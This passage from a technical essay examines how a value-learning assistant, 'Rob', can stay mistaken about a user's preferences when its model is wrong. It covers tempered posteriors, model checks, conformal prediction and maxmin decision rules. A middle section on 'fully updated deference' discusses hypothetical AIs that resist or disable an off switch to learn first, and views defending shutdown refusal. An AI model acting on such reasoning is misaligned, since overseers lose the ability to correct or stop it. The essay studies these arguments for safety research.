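Rob would have the same difficulty. Say he starts with a 1% belief that neither of his original hypotheses about Alice is true, and splits the rest equally between them. After she accepts 14 times out of 20, his belief in "something else" depends on what he thinks it predicted. His belief rises to 8% if it predicted a 50% chance of acceptance each time, to 30% if it predicted a 70% chance, and to 99.999% if it predicted the exact sequence of answers she gave. His original hypotheses are false in all three cases, and the phrase "something else" gives no reason to favour one case over another.

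Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New theory about old evidence*, work out what a Bayesian can still do with a catch-all. In their example, a food inspector assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection in a careful kitchen and a 20% chance in a careless one. She tests five dishes and all are positive. This favours "careless" over "careful" by 3.2 million to 1, but even a careless kitchen would produce this result only about three times in 10,000. So she thinks of a third possibility, that her test strips are contaminated, which would make five positives certain.

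That possibility was part of the catch-all before she thought of it. Wenmackers and Romeijn follow the philosopher Abner Shimony in refusing to give the catch-all a definite prior, and they leave its likelihood unspecified too. When a new hypothesis arrives, they carve it out of the catch-all, which the philosopher John Earman called shaving off. (Earman worried that later theories would get ever smaller shares of the original probability.) The ratios between the old hypotheses don't change when this happens, but their absolute probabilities depend on an unknown number.

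A scientist can often compare theories using only ratios, but Rob needs more because he has to choose between booking and deferring. He needs to know how probable "something else" is, what the hotel would be worth to Alice if it were true, and how far he could then trust her answer. The catch-all supplies none of these. Lindley's allies suggested treating the known probabilities as conditional on the list being complete, and betting accordingly. But a conditional bet is called off if its condition fails, whereas a hotel booking still stands if the list turns out to be incomplete.

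Savage himself thought the catch-all workable only if one could believe in good faith that "something else" was rather improbable. That is hard to believe about a model of a human being. On the other hand, Shimony, in *Vindication*, warns against giving unspecified doubts too much weight. If a vague suspicion of bias were enough to undermine every test, he argues, inquiry would stop. In Rob's case a doubt with no content counts against trusting Alice's answer as much as it counts against booking the hotel, so it doesn't favour asking her. (Some decision rules work with a whole set of models and no single prior over them, but those are no longer Bayesian in the ordinary sense.)

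### Every model a computer could run

A more ambitious designer could try to use the *universal prior*, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It includes every computable hypothesis, each expressed as a program, and halves a program's weight for every extra bit of length. If some program describes how Alice behaves, the prior already contains it, even if Rob's designers never considered politeness.

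The guarantee about prediction from *Embedded Agency* applies here too. A learner with this prior predicts almost as well as the true program, with a total excess surprise of at most ln 2 nats for each bit of the program's length. If the shortest accurate program for Alice were a million bits long, the bound would be about 693,000 nats. Predicting 90% acceptance when the truth is 70% adds 0.154 nats per suggestion, so in the worst case Rob could keep doing this for 4.5 million suggestions without exceeding the bound. He would probably learn much faster, since cruder programs that also predict 70% are far shorter, but the guarantee doesn't ensure this.

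No computer can calculate the universal prior exactly, so any usable version leaves out some hypotheses, and the true one may be among those left out. The ideal learner's hypotheses also exclude the learner itself, because it isn't a computable process. If Alice's behaviour depends on what the learner does, those hypotheses may not include a correct model of her.

The more basic problem is that predicting Alice's behaviour still doesn't reveal what she wants. Designers could instead put the prior on pairs of planners and reward functions, but Armstrong and Mindermann found that simplicity doesn't help in that case. If the explanation people would endorse is 100 bits longer than an absurd one, a simplicity prior favours the absurd one by about 10³⁰ to 1. Both predict the same behaviour, so observing more of it doesn't change those odds.

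### Fully updated deference

If someone did find a prior from which an agent could learn a great deal about what humans want, the agent would have a reason to defer while it was learning. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has argued that this reason wouldn't last, an objection known as the problem of *fully updated deference*.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the usual argument for deference with an AI that thinks people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples, each with equal probability. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer screams and runs for the off switch. The AI infers that blue paperclips were wrong. If it picks one of the other two products, it has a 50% chance of being right, and if it makes half of each, it achieves half of what is possible. Letting the programmer switch it off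 is better than either if people left to themselves would achieve more than half of what is possible. With a million possibilities instead of two, deferring would be better even if people achieved very little.

But the AI can also refuse to be switched off, find out whether people want red paperclips or yellow staples, and then make the right one. By its own standards, the only loss is the effort of finding out. Uncertainty gives it a reason to prefer human control over guessing, but not over learning first and then acting. If it can foresee that it will learn later, it has a reason to resist being switched off now.

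The same thing can happen in the hotel example. If Alice's answer is misleading 2% of the time, deferring to her is worth 39.68. If Rob could read her email and find out for certain whether she wanted the hotel, deciding for himself would be worth 40.5. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the absence of another source of the same information as a condition on the off-switch result, alongside well-calibrated uncertainty and a rational human. An agent with such a source may prefer to disable the switch and learn before deciding.

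An agent that maximises expected value averages over a doubt that it can never resolve, so the doubt doesn't keep it deferential. Rob has such a doubt in the hierarchical example, where his belief that Alice likes the suggestions stays at 70% for ever. His 30% doubt lowers the expected value of a table from 1 to 0.4. He acts as he would if he were certain that a table was worth 0.4 to her, and he doesn't ask, because he doesn't expect to learn anything from the answer.

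Yudkowsky wants a different kind of doubt, which Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes as an agent seeing itself the way its programmers see it, as unfinished, possibly faulty in ways it can't detect, and in need of outside correction. The agent's formula for learning from the programmers might itself be wrong, in a sense that "isn't just one more kind of uncertainty to be summed over". An agent with ordinary uncertainty about its goals would have no use for the programmers once it had learned everything its formula could extract from them. In the extreme case, it would take the programmers apart to get that information. The page suggests that the agent might imagine building a machine while being prone to errors, and ask how it would want that machine to behave. It offers no formal version of the idea.

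### Replies to the argument

Stuart Russell, founder of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) and the best-known advocate of assistance games, disputes the argument. In the 2022 exchange he points out that "keep observing" is itself an action. An AI that uses scarce resources or blocks a railway line while it watches can't be sure that people will allow it, so it has a reason to propose that action too and wait for permission. He also objects to the paperclip example, arguing that an AI could become sure that people want the universe filled with paperclips only if its designers had given every other possibility a probability of zero.

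Yudkowsky answers that the AI stops exploring when it no longer expects to find useful evidence, however uncertain it still is. Rob, for example, stops asking at 70%. Russell's point about observation is sound as long as the AI has a good model of when and why people object, which the off-switch theorem also requires.

Some defenders of assistance games reply that the argument conflates two problems. Suppose the prior includes what people truly want, and the AI resists shutdown because it believes shutdown would be bad by every standard it still considers possible. One of those standards is the true one, so unless the AI is wrong about the facts, shutdown really would be bad, and people should be glad it resisted. If the prior leaves out what people want, the problem is misspecification, and "fully updated deference" is not a separate problem.

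This seems right, but it doesn't answer Carey's complaint about the off switch. If uncertainty about preferences protects people only when the prior is right, it can't protect them from a wrong prior. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) makes a related complaint, that the off-switch result assumes an AI that already aims at human utility, which nobody yet knows how to build.

A more practical defence is that full updating may be a long way off. An agent with a lot left to learn will keep asking questions, and researchers may improve its human model before it runs out of them. This could work in some settings. But how long updating takes depends on the model, and a misspecified agent can finish quickly, as happened after about five suggestions with Rob's original model.

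Other people accept the conclusion and don't mind it, for much the same reason that Milli and colleagues gave for disobeying bad orders. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, also doubts that complying with shutdown is always desirable, and focuses on cases where an agent's actions would lead to catastrophe. Those who accept autonomy add that a good reasoner would still notice if it had gone wrong. If frightened people tried to switch it off and its model assigned that a probability of one in a billion, it should suspect that its list of hypotheses was incomplete and look for new ones.

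That would be sensible behaviour, but Bayes' rule doesn't produce it. The food inspector had to consider possibilities outside her model to think of the contaminated strips. The safeguard also works only if the protest is improbable under the agent's model. An agent that believes people often panic at plans that are good for them would expect the protest and learn nothing from it, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem guarantees that some model of this kind fits the behaviour. Polite Alice, for example, never surprises Rob once he expects her to accept 70% of his suggestions.

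### Whether anyone can write the prior

According to the 2022 account of the exchange, the crux is whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of what people want that can't be corrected. For a Bayesian agent, the question is whether anyone can write a prior that leads to the right answer, or close to it, once the agent has seen all the evidence it can get.

Russell thinks an AI's objective only needs to be close to what people want. If the AI maximised an objective that was 0.1% off, so that people received 99.9% of the possible value, they would probably do far better than they could unaided. He also argues that writing a rule for learning values is progress, just as a method for finding square roots is progress over guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agrees that such a rule is almost certainly much simpler than a full list of human values. But he expects every rule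 that anyone can now state to converge, after all the evidence is in, on an average far from what people want, and he thinks maximising this average would destroy everything they value.

Neither of them proves his case. The 99.9% measures how well things turn out for people, so it assumes that the prior leads to a good outcome. Skalse and Abate showed, for small errors in the discount rate, that a nearly correct human model doesn't guarantee this. But their results, like Armstrong and Mindermann's, concern the worst case and don't show that every prior people can write will end in disaster. Good enough priors already exist for narrow tasks with one or two unknowns, but nobody has produced one for everything a person wants.

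If somebody did write the right prior, the agent would eventually stop deferring, and no harm would come of it. An agent with a slightly wrong prior would also stop deferring, and as Yudkowsky points out, it wouldn't let anyone fix the error in the prior.

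## Tempered posteriors and model checks

A wider prior helps only if someone has thought to include the right hypothesis. Statisticians who expect every candidate model to be wrong have other methods. Some give the data less weight, so a wrong model becomes confident more slowly or not at all. Others compare the model's predictions with what happened. Statisticians designed most of these methods for estimation and forecasting, so an agent that uses them may or may not keep asking Alice what she wants.

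### Making the data count for less

A *tempered posterior* raises the likelihood to a power η, usually below one:

$$P_\eta(\text{reward} \mid \text{data}) \propto P(\text{data} \mid \text{reward})^{\eta} \times P(\text{reward})$$

The power η is called the *learning rate*. At η = 1 the update is Bayes' rule, and at η = 0 the agent never learns. At η = 0.1, ten answers count as much as one would under Bayes' rule.

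Rob started with even odds, so tempering multiplies the logarithm of his odds by η. After polite Alice accepted 14 of 20 suggestions, ordinary updating gave him odds of 5,300 to 1 that she likes them. With η = 0.1 the odds are about 2.4 to 1, so he is 70% sure. He still leans the wrong way, but he is open to correction. However, tempering only delays his overconfidence. After 200 suggestions and 140 acceptances, the tempered odds also reach 5,300 to 1.

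The best-known justification for changing Bayes' rule in this way comes from Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*. If the model is wrong, no parameter value is true, so they ask which value has the smallest expected *loss*, a measure of how badly a value θ fits an observation *x*. They then choose the new belief distribution ν that minimises

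$$\int l(\theta, x)\,\nu(d\theta) + D(\nu \,\|\, \pi),$$

the average loss under the new beliefs plus their KL divergence from the prior π. The solution is proportional to $e^{-l(\theta,x)}\pi(\theta)$. The divergence term follows from a requirement of coherence: a learner should end up with the same beliefs whether it processes two observations together or one after the other.

If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, this solution is Bayes' rule, and it concentrates on the pseudo-true parameter. Ordinary updating therefore makes sense even to someone who thinks the model is false, if they want the member of the family closest to the true distribution.

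The argument supports tempering less directly than some later papers suggest. Bissiri and colleagues treat the weight on the data as settled when the loss is logarithmic, and as open for other losses, such as squared error, whose scale is arbitrary. Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, argue that the weight is open in both cases, because multiplying a loss by a constant doesn't change which parameter minimises it. Either way, tempering doesn't change the target, and "she likes them" is the hypothesis closest to Alice's behaviour at every learning rate.

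### A regression that ordinary Bayes gets wrong

Besides slowing the learner down, tempering can improve its inferences. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, constructed a simple problem in which ordinary Bayes fails badly and a smaller learning rate corrects the failure.

The learner has to predict an outcome that depends on four variables, and it may use up to 50. A coin toss determines whether each data point is an ordinary noisy observation or one in which all the variables and the outcome are exactly zero. The zero points lie exactly on the correct regression line. The learner's only mistake is to assume that the noise is the same everywhere. The learner's model family still contains the correct regression line, which is part of the family's closest approximation to the truth.

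When the noise really was constant, ordinary Bayes performed very well. With the easy points mixed in, it used far too many variables, predicted poorly and overestimated its accuracy. It recovered with enough data, but recovery took longer with 100 candidate variables than with 50.

The problem comes from averaging over models. Uncertainty about the weights of surplus variables adds spread to the predictions everywhere except at the easy points, where those variables are zero. A mixture of overcomplicated models can therefore approximate the uneven noise, which no single model in the family can do. Bayes' rule gives these models more weight as a result, even though the mixture's estimate of the average outcome is worse.

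Their remedy, SafeBayes, chooses the learning rate from the data. It tries a series of rates from 1 down to 1/256. For each rate, it goes through the data in order, computes the tempered posterior from the points so far, and records how surprising the next point is under each parameter value, averaged over that posterior. It then picks the rate with the lowest total surprise. Ordinary Bayes averages the predictions before measuring the surprise, but SafeBayes averages the surprise itself because averaged predictions can score well even when the individual parameter values predict poorly. In a version of the problem with 100 data points, SafeBayes chose a rate of about 0.4. In the main experiments, it performed far better than ordinary Bayes when the model was wrong and almost as well when it was right.

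SafeBayes wouldn't help Rob. Grünwald and van Ommen explain that it picks a small learning rate only if the ordinary posterior fails to concentrate, and Rob's concentrates quickly. "She likes them" predicts Alice's answers better on average, so any probability Rob leaves on "she dislikes them" adds to the total surprise. If Alice accepts at her average rate, the best learning rate on the list is 1, the same rate Rob started with.

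Wu and Martin compared SafeBayes with three other ways of choosing the rate. One matches the amount of information the posterior gains to a benchmark, and another does the same with the posterior's spread. The third, by Syring and Martin, resamples the data repeatedly to find the rate at which a 95% credible interval would contain its target about 95% of the time. It generally came closest to that coverage, though in some examples the misspecification was too severe for any of the four methods to work.

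For the cook with the kitchen scale, a learning rate of 1/9 widens the interval from 0.2 to the correct 0.6 grams. Newer methods serve the same purpose. *Fast Calibration of Generalized Posteriors via Dirichlet Reweighting* (2026) makes the resampling faster, and Onizuka (2026), in *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence*, derives a formula for the rate. *Location–Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors* (2025) instead corrects the posterior's centre and width afterwards, so that in large samples the choice of rate no longer matters.

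But the methods that calibrate intervals under misspecification aim at the pseudo-true parameter, which for Rob is still the wrong answer.

### Coarsening: a limit on what the data can teach

A fixed learning rate only delays false certainty, so one could let the rate fall as the data accumulate. Miller and Dunson (2015) give a reason to do this in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*. They suppose that the observed data are a slightly corrupted version of what the model would have produced, so the learner should condition on the model having produced something close to the observed data rather than exactly those data.

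They measure closeness by KL divergence and treat the permitted distance as unknown, with an average of 1/*a*. The result, which they call a *coarsened posterior*, is approximately a tempered posterior with a learning rate that depends on the number of observations *n*:

$$\eta = \frac{a}{a+n}, \qquad \text{effective sample size} = \frac{an}{a+n} < a.$$

However much data the learner collects, it never counts for more than *a* observations.

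In their example, an experimenter wants to know whether a process like a coin toss is fair, but the records may be slightly off. To tolerate errors of about 2 percentage points, the experimenter sets *a* = 1/(2 × 0.02²) = 1,250. If the recorded rate of heads is 51%, an ordinary posterior eventually rules out a fair coin, while the coarsened posterior still favours one. If the recorded rate is 56%, both reject fairness once there are enough data.

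For polite Alice, *a* = 2 is small enough to stop Rob from becoming certain. The table assumes that she accepts 70% of the suggestions and gives his odds that she likes them.

| Suggestions | Ordinary Bayes | Fixed learning rate of 0.1 | Coarsened, *a* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5,300 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 | 2.2 to 1 |
| 200 | about 10³⁷ to 1 | 5,300 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 |
| No limit | No limit | No limit | 2.4 to 1 |

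The drawback is that Rob never learns fully, even when his model is right. If Alice behaves just as he assumes, his odds level off at about 10 to 1 when she likes the suggestions and about 15 to 1 when she dislikes them. Miller and Dunson say the main disadvantage is that the posterior can be more spread out than one would like if the model turns out to be better than expected.

The designer also has to choose *a*, which means guessing how wrong the model is. The formula from the coin example gives *a* = 2 for an error of 50 percentage points, the gap between the 20% of disliked suggestions that Rob expects Alice to accept and the 70% she does accept. The formula is only a rough guide this far from a fair coin. A designer who allowed for errors of 2 points would set *a* = 1,250, and Rob would be practically certain after 20 suggestions. A designer who expects Alice's answers to be off by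 50 points presumably suspects that she is being polite, and could include that in the model. Miller and Dunson agree that modelling the corruption is the most sensible approach when it is easy.

### Doubting the old answers and trusting the next one

Both methods keep Rob asking for longer. He stops once his odds pass 8 to 1, and a learning rate of 0.1 raises the number of suggestions this takes from about five to about 48. With *a* = 2, his odds never get that high. At 2.4 to 1, he values reserving a table outright at 0.40 and deferring at 0.57, so he asks. With the slightly larger limit at *a* = 5, he stops asking after about 160 suggestions.

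However, Rob keeps asking only because he treats past and future answers inconsistently. Tempering and coarsening change his belief about what Alice wants, but not his forecast of how informative her next answer will be. With η = 0.1, he gives her last 20 answers the weight of two, but expects her next answer to carry full weight.

Suppose he also discounted the next answer. With two hypotheses and yes-or-no answers, tempering gives exactly the same beliefs as ordinary updating with a different model of the human. At η = 0.1, Alice accepts 62% of the suggestions she likes and 54% of those she dislikes in that model. She is therefore only 1.16 times (4.5^0.1) as likely to accept a suggestion if she likes it.

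If Rob used this model throughout, his odds would still be 2.4 to 1 after 20 suggestions. But he would value deferring at only 0.28, less than the 0.40 he expects from reserving without asking. He would have stopped asking after about five suggestions, as he did without tempering. False certainty returns because the equivalent model is also misspecified, and 62% is closer than 54% to Alice's actual 70%.

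*When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (McAlinn and Takanashi, 2026) distinguishes a *belief posterior*, which follows from a probability model of the data, from a *decision posterior*, which is a rule for weighting options according to their past losses. The two coincide only if the loss comes from some likelihood, apart from its scale and any term that doesn't involve the parameter. Otherwise the rule may be sensible, but its weights are not beliefs about the world. Rob's tempered posterior does have a likelihood behind it, but that likelihood describes a woman whose answers carry almost no information. Rob's mistake is to take his belief from that likelihood and the value of asking from a different one.

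Tempering doesn't repair his forecasts of her behaviour either. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, prove that in moderate to large samples the learning rate has almost no effect on predictions, whether or not the model is correct. Once the posterior has concentrated, its predictions are those of the single best parameter value. At 200 suggestions, a Rob with η = 0.1 is again predicting that Alice will accept 90%. (Coarsened posteriors fall outside this result because they never concentrate.)

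To calibrate predictions, Wu and Martin propose tempering the forecast itself. They had insurance in mind, where a simple model may underestimate the chance of very large claims. Raising the forecast to a power below one fattens its tail. In Rob's case, a power of about 0.39 would turn the forecast of 90% into the correct 70%. He would then predict Alice's acceptances well but would still be sure that she likes what she accepts.

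### Checking the model from outside

A *posterior predictive check* tests whether the fitted model could plausibly have produced the data. The statistician simulates new data sets from the model, computes a summary of each, and checks whether the real data set stands out. The *p-value* is the share of simulated data sets at least as extreme as the real one.

Rob's favoured hypothesis predicts 18 acceptances in 20, and Alice gave 14. If the hypothesis were true, she would give 14 or fewer only about 1.1% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.011). The other hypothesis fits much worse. It predicts four acceptances, and if it were true, the chance of 14 or more would be about two in a million. Rob's posterior only compares the two hypotheses with each other, so he can be 99.98% sure of the first even though it fits poorly.

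Gelman and Shalizi regard such checks as an essential part of statistics that falls outside Bayesian updating. They follow George Box, who held that fitting a model and criticising it are different activities. A check needs no alternative hypothesis, which avoids Barnard's difficulty with "something else". The hypothesis that Rob believes fails the check if Alice's answers are improbable under it. Similarly, physicists at the start of the twentieth century knew that Newtonian physics had problems before they had a replacement.

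One of their examples is a study by Gelman and Gary King of how redrawing electoral districts affects American state legislatures. Gelman and King began with the standard model, which assumes that redistricting shifts every state's partisan bias by the same amount. A plot of the data showed that this assumption was wrong. In their replacement model, redistricting mainly reduced partisan bias, whichever party the bias had favored. Computing the first model's posterior more accurately would not have revealed this effect.

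The usual p-value for a model check uses the same data to fit the model and to test it. As Zafar and Nicholls explain, this usually makes false alarms rarer than the stated rate, so the check is less sensitive than it looks.

More seriously for Rob, a check needs data that he may never collect. If Alice has accepted seven of ten suggestions, *p* is still about 0.07. Rob decided to stop asking after about five and simply reserve tables, so he sees no more acceptances or refusals. A compulsory trial period, like the ten orders that Milli and colleagues' robot obeys, would at least give him more answers for a while.

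A model check also measures how badly the model fits, which is different from how wrong its conclusion is. Suppose Alice is less polite and accepts only 10 of 20 suggestions that she dislikes. Rob concludes correctly, at about 300 to 1, that she dislikes them. But he would expect only four acceptances if she disliked them, so *p* is about 0.003, lower than when he was wrong. A flexible enough model never fails the check, even when its conclusion is wrong. The hierarchical Rob, who learned both acceptance rates from the data, predicts about 14 acceptances in 20, so he passes the check easily but still reserves tables that Alice doesn't want.

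Zafar and Nicholls tried to combine the two approaches by taking the lowest learning rate at which the model still passes a check. In their case study, a model of how the meanings of words change over time, this improved predictions in every example, though they warn that it is easy to construct cases where it fails. Le (2026), in *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?*, found a large class of such cases. In ordinary linear regression with Gaussian noise of known variance and a flat prior, the check gives the same p-value at every learning rate. If the variance is unknown and the prior is the standard uninformative one, the chosen rate doesn't depend on the data. In simulations the chosen rate was far too low, which made prediction intervals 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as those from better methods.

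### Who acts on the alarm

Gelman and Shalizi compare a statistician using Bayesian software to an employer with an agent. The agent has a list of hypotheses and learns only by updating on data. The employer knows that the list is incomplete, checks the agent's work and changes the model when it fails. In their account, model checking works because the person overseeing it doesn't believe the model.

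Rob is the agent in this comparison, and no statistician checks his model in daily use. He could respond to a failed check by searching for a better model. That can be useful, but he might settle on the hypothesis that Alice enjoys the restaurants and is often busy, which predicts her acceptances exactly as well as politeness does. He could ask Alice whether she likes his suggestions, but she would probably say yes to be polite. Or he could stop making reservations and tell his designers about the failed check, and they could find out which restaurants she books when nobody is suggesting any.

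The last response keeps a human involved, but Rob's own calculation gives him no reason to choose it, because that calculation doesn't use the p-value. Somebody has to program the response separately and decide how bad a fit should trigger it. Gelman and Shalizi say that, with enough data, an analyst could reject any model now used in the social sciences. An agent that stopped at every failed check would eventually stop permanently because of errors that make no difference to anyone. Gelman and Shalizi recommend designing tests around the errors that would undermine a particular conclusion. For Rob, one such error could be suggesting the restaurant that gave Alice food poisoning.

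### Stacking

Another way to use several wrong models is *stacking*, which *Bayesian Aggregation* compares with ordinary Bayesian averaging. Stacking combines the models' forecasts using the weights that would have predicted held-out data best. It isn't designed to identify the true model, so the weights need not concentrate on one model as data accumulate.

If Rob's forecast gives "likes" a share of 5/7 and "dislikes" a share of 2/7, it predicts a 70% acceptance rate, which is Alice's true rate. With unlimited data the shares would stay at those values, and Rob would predict that rate exactly even though both hypotheses are false.

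The share of 5/7 depends only on how often Alice says yes, so it is not a 71% probability that she likes the suggestions. If Rob read it that way, he would value reserving at 0.43 and deferring at 0.59, and would keep asking. But if she were polite enough to accept 85% of the suggestions, the share would rise to 93% and he would stop asking her, even though she liked them no better than before. Stacking corrects forecasts of behaviour but does not detect errors in how the behaviour is interpreted.

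### Robots that estimate how well their model fits

Some robots carry out a kind of model check as they learn. Bobu, Fisac and colleagues studied a robot arm that learns from demonstrations and from people pushing it in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020). The robot estimates both the reward function and β, the reliability of the human. If a push looks sensible under some reward function the robot considers, the estimate of β is high and the robot learns from the push. Otherwise the estimate is low and the push hardly changes the robot's beliefs.

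This would help Rob when Alice orders the mediocre hotel that takes dogs, a feature missing from his model. A low β stops him from drawing a false conclusion about quietness from her order.

But it doesn't make him obey the order. A low β can mean that Rob's model lacks a feature or that Alice is careless, but his calculation treats both as carelessness. In the hotel example, he stopped deferring when β fell to about 0.15 because he expected too little from her decisions. A designer who wants the robot to defer more when its model fits poorly has to add that rule explicitly.

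The method fails differently with polite Alice, because a false hypothesis fits her behaviour well. If she likes the restaurant, a table is worth 1 to her, and the Boltzmann formula gives a 70% acceptance rate at β = 0.85. If she dislikes it, no positive β gives a rate above 50%. When Rob compares the two hypotheses, each at its best-fitting β, he favours "likes" by about 5 to 1 after 20 suggestions and 14 million to 1 after 200. He concludes that she likes the restaurants and is somewhat unreliable.

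### Asking for help at a guaranteed rate

*Conformal prediction* avoids the need for a correct model by testing the agent's confidence on past cases. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies it to robots that plan with a language model. If someone tells such a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one, the language model scores several possible actions. Beforehand, the researchers collect cases in which people have marked the right action, and record how the model scored it. They use these scores to set a cut-off that the right action would exceed in, say, 90% of cases. In a new case, the robot keeps every action above the cut-off. If only one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person.

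The guarantee that the right action is among those kept holds no matter how poor the language model's scores are. A worse model leaves more actions above the cut-off, so the robot asks more often. But the guarantee requires new cases to resemble the ones used for calibration, so it can fail if the robot's own behaviour changes what people ask for. It also holds only on average over many cases, so it can fail badly for one kind of request.

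Conformal prediction does better with polite Alice than any posterior in this section, at least at first. Suppose Rob is sure she likes his suggestions, so he scores "she will accept" at 0.9 and "she will refuse" at 0.1. He calibrates on 100 past suggestions, 30 of which she refused. To include her actual answer 90% of the time, he must set the cut-off low enough to keep both answers, so he asks her every time, although his posterior leaves him no doubt.

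But the calibration cases record only what Alice answered. A guarantee about what she wants would need cases labeled with what she wanted, and her answers can't provide those labels. When Rob asks about each restaurant, seven times out of ten Alice says yes and goes to dinner somewhere she dislikes.

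## Decisions with a set of models: ambiguity and misspecification aversion

Tempering and coarsening leave an agent with one probability distribution over what Alice wants, and the agent chooses by averaging over it. This averaging turned Rob's permanent 30% doubt about the restaurants into a firm value of 0.4 for a table. Economists and statisticians have developed rules for agents that keep several distributions and don't average over them. Most of these rules are for agents that don't know which of their models is right, though a few newer ones are for agents that suspect none of them is right.

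### Ellsberg's urn

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Someone will draw one ball, and a player can choose among bets that pay 1 unit.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 1 | 0 | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1 | 0 | 1 | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| Black or yellow | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |

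Many people prefer "red" to "black", and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". Both times they pick the bet whose chance of winning they know. No single probability distribution can explain both choices, because the first implies that the probability of black is below 1/3 and the second implies that it is above 1/3.

The choices also break Savage's *sure-thing principle*. The second pair of bets is the first pair with a prize for yellow added to both, and a prize that two bets share shouldn't affect which is better. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that many reasonable people don't follow Savage's axioms in such cases and don't wish to, and that their choices are deliberate and orderly. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, sets out the 90-ball version and defends the choices as rational, at least when the stakes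 are high enough. Economists call this preference for known probabilities *ambiguity aversion*.

### Checking a conclusion over a class of models

Statisticians had a related worry about priors, because two careful people can start from different ones and neither can show that the other is wrong. In *robust Bayesian analysis*, whose best-known advocate is James Berger, the analyst repeats the calculation for every prior or likelihood in a class of reasonable ones and relies only on conclusions that hold for all of them.

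Rob can try this on polite Alice, who accepted 14 of 20 suggestions she disliked. Suppose he first varies the prior odds that she likes them, from 10 to 1 against to 10 to 1 in favour. The final odds then range from 530 to 1 to 53,000 to 1 in favour. The false conclusion that she likes the suggestions therefore passes the check easily.

Varying the likelihood works better. If Rob allows Alice to accept anywhere from 20% to 70% of the suggestions she dislikes, and returns to even starting odds, his probability that she likes the suggestions ranges from 4% to 99.98%. He can see that the answer depends almost entirely on an assumption he can't defend. But if he had allowed only rates from 20% to 30%, every probability in the range would have been above 97%, and he would have accepted the false conclusion again.

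A range like this is a simple *credal set*, a closed and convex set of probability distributions (convex means that any blend of two members is also a member). The philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley helped establish such sets as a way to describe a person's beliefs. A credal set can distinguish a coin known to be fair from a coin about which one knows nothing, which a single probability of one half can't, but it doesn't by itself determine which action to take.

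### The worst case over a set

In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave an axiomatic basis for a rule that does. The *maxmin* rule gives each option *f* its lowest expected value over the set *C*, and picks the option for which this is highest:

$$V(f) = \min_{p \in C} E_p[u(f)]$$

Here *u*(*f*) is how good the result of *f* is. For the urn, where black's share can be anywhere from 0 to 2/3, the rule values the four bets at 1/3, 0, 1/3 and 2/3, so it recommends the choices that Savage's theory rules out.

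In the restaurant example, it protects Alice if the set of models is wide enough. A table is worth 1 to her if she wants it and −1 if she doesn't. When the models' probabilities that she wants it range from 4% to 99.98%, reserving is worth −0.91 at worst and doing nothing is worth 0, so Rob does nothing. With the narrower set, reserving is worth at least 0.95, so he reserves a table she doesn't want.

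Maxmin is a rule for someone who believes the set contains the true model. Formenti follows a standard distinction between misspecification and two milder kinds of uncertainty, risk and ambiguity. *Risk* is uncertainty about the outcome when one knows the probabilities. *Ambiguity* is uncertainty about which model in a set is correct, when one of them is. Ellsberg's urn involves only risk and ambiguity, because the set includes every possible mixture of black and yellow. An agent facing ambiguity is like one with parameter uncertainty, except that it puts no prior on the parameter.

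### A penalty that grows with distance

If the set included every conceivable distribution in order to cover misspecification, maxmin would judge each option by its worst possible outcome, and Rob would never book anything. Hansen and Marinacci (2016) warn in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification* that if the set of possible errors is too large, there may be little of value to say about the decision.

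Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, avoid this by letting every distribution into the calculation but charging for the implausible ones. Their rule values an option *f* at

$$V(f) = \min_{p} \left\{ E_p[u(f)] + \min_{q \in Q} c(p,q) \right\}.$$

- *Q* is the set of *structured models*, the ones somebody has a substantive reason to propose. For a government choosing a climate policy, these would be the available climate models.
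- *p* is any distribution at all. If it isn't in *Q*, it is an *unstructured model*. Nobody believes in it particularly, and it serves only to test how badly the option could do if the structured models were somewhat wrong.
- *c*(*p*, *q*) is the penalty for moving from *q* to *p*. It is zero only when the two are the same.
- The inner minimum measures the penalty from the nearest structured model, so an unstructured model has less influence the further it lies from all of them.

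It may help to imagine an opponent who wants the option to look bad. The opponent may pick any distribution, but the penalty for that distribution is added to the option's value, so the opponent picks one that makes the option look much worse while staying close to Rob's models.

The most convenient penalty is λ times the KL divergence of *p* from *q*, where λ is a positive number. A *lower* λ means more fear of misspecification, because departures from the structured models cost less. With this penalty nobody needs to search through all possible distributions, since the rule reduces to

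$$V(f) = \min_{q \in Q} \; -\lambda \log E_q\!\left[e^{-u(f)/\lambda}\right],$$

which uses only the structured models.

The two versions of the hotel example, with values from −10 to 90 and from −40 to 60, can serve as two structured models. Not booking is worth zero.

| λ | Value of booking, first model only | Value of booking, both models |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 40 | 10 |
| 100 | 35.9 | 5.9 |
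| 20 | 22.3 | −7.7 |
| 5 | 5.0 | −25.0 |
| Approaching 0 | −10 | −40 |

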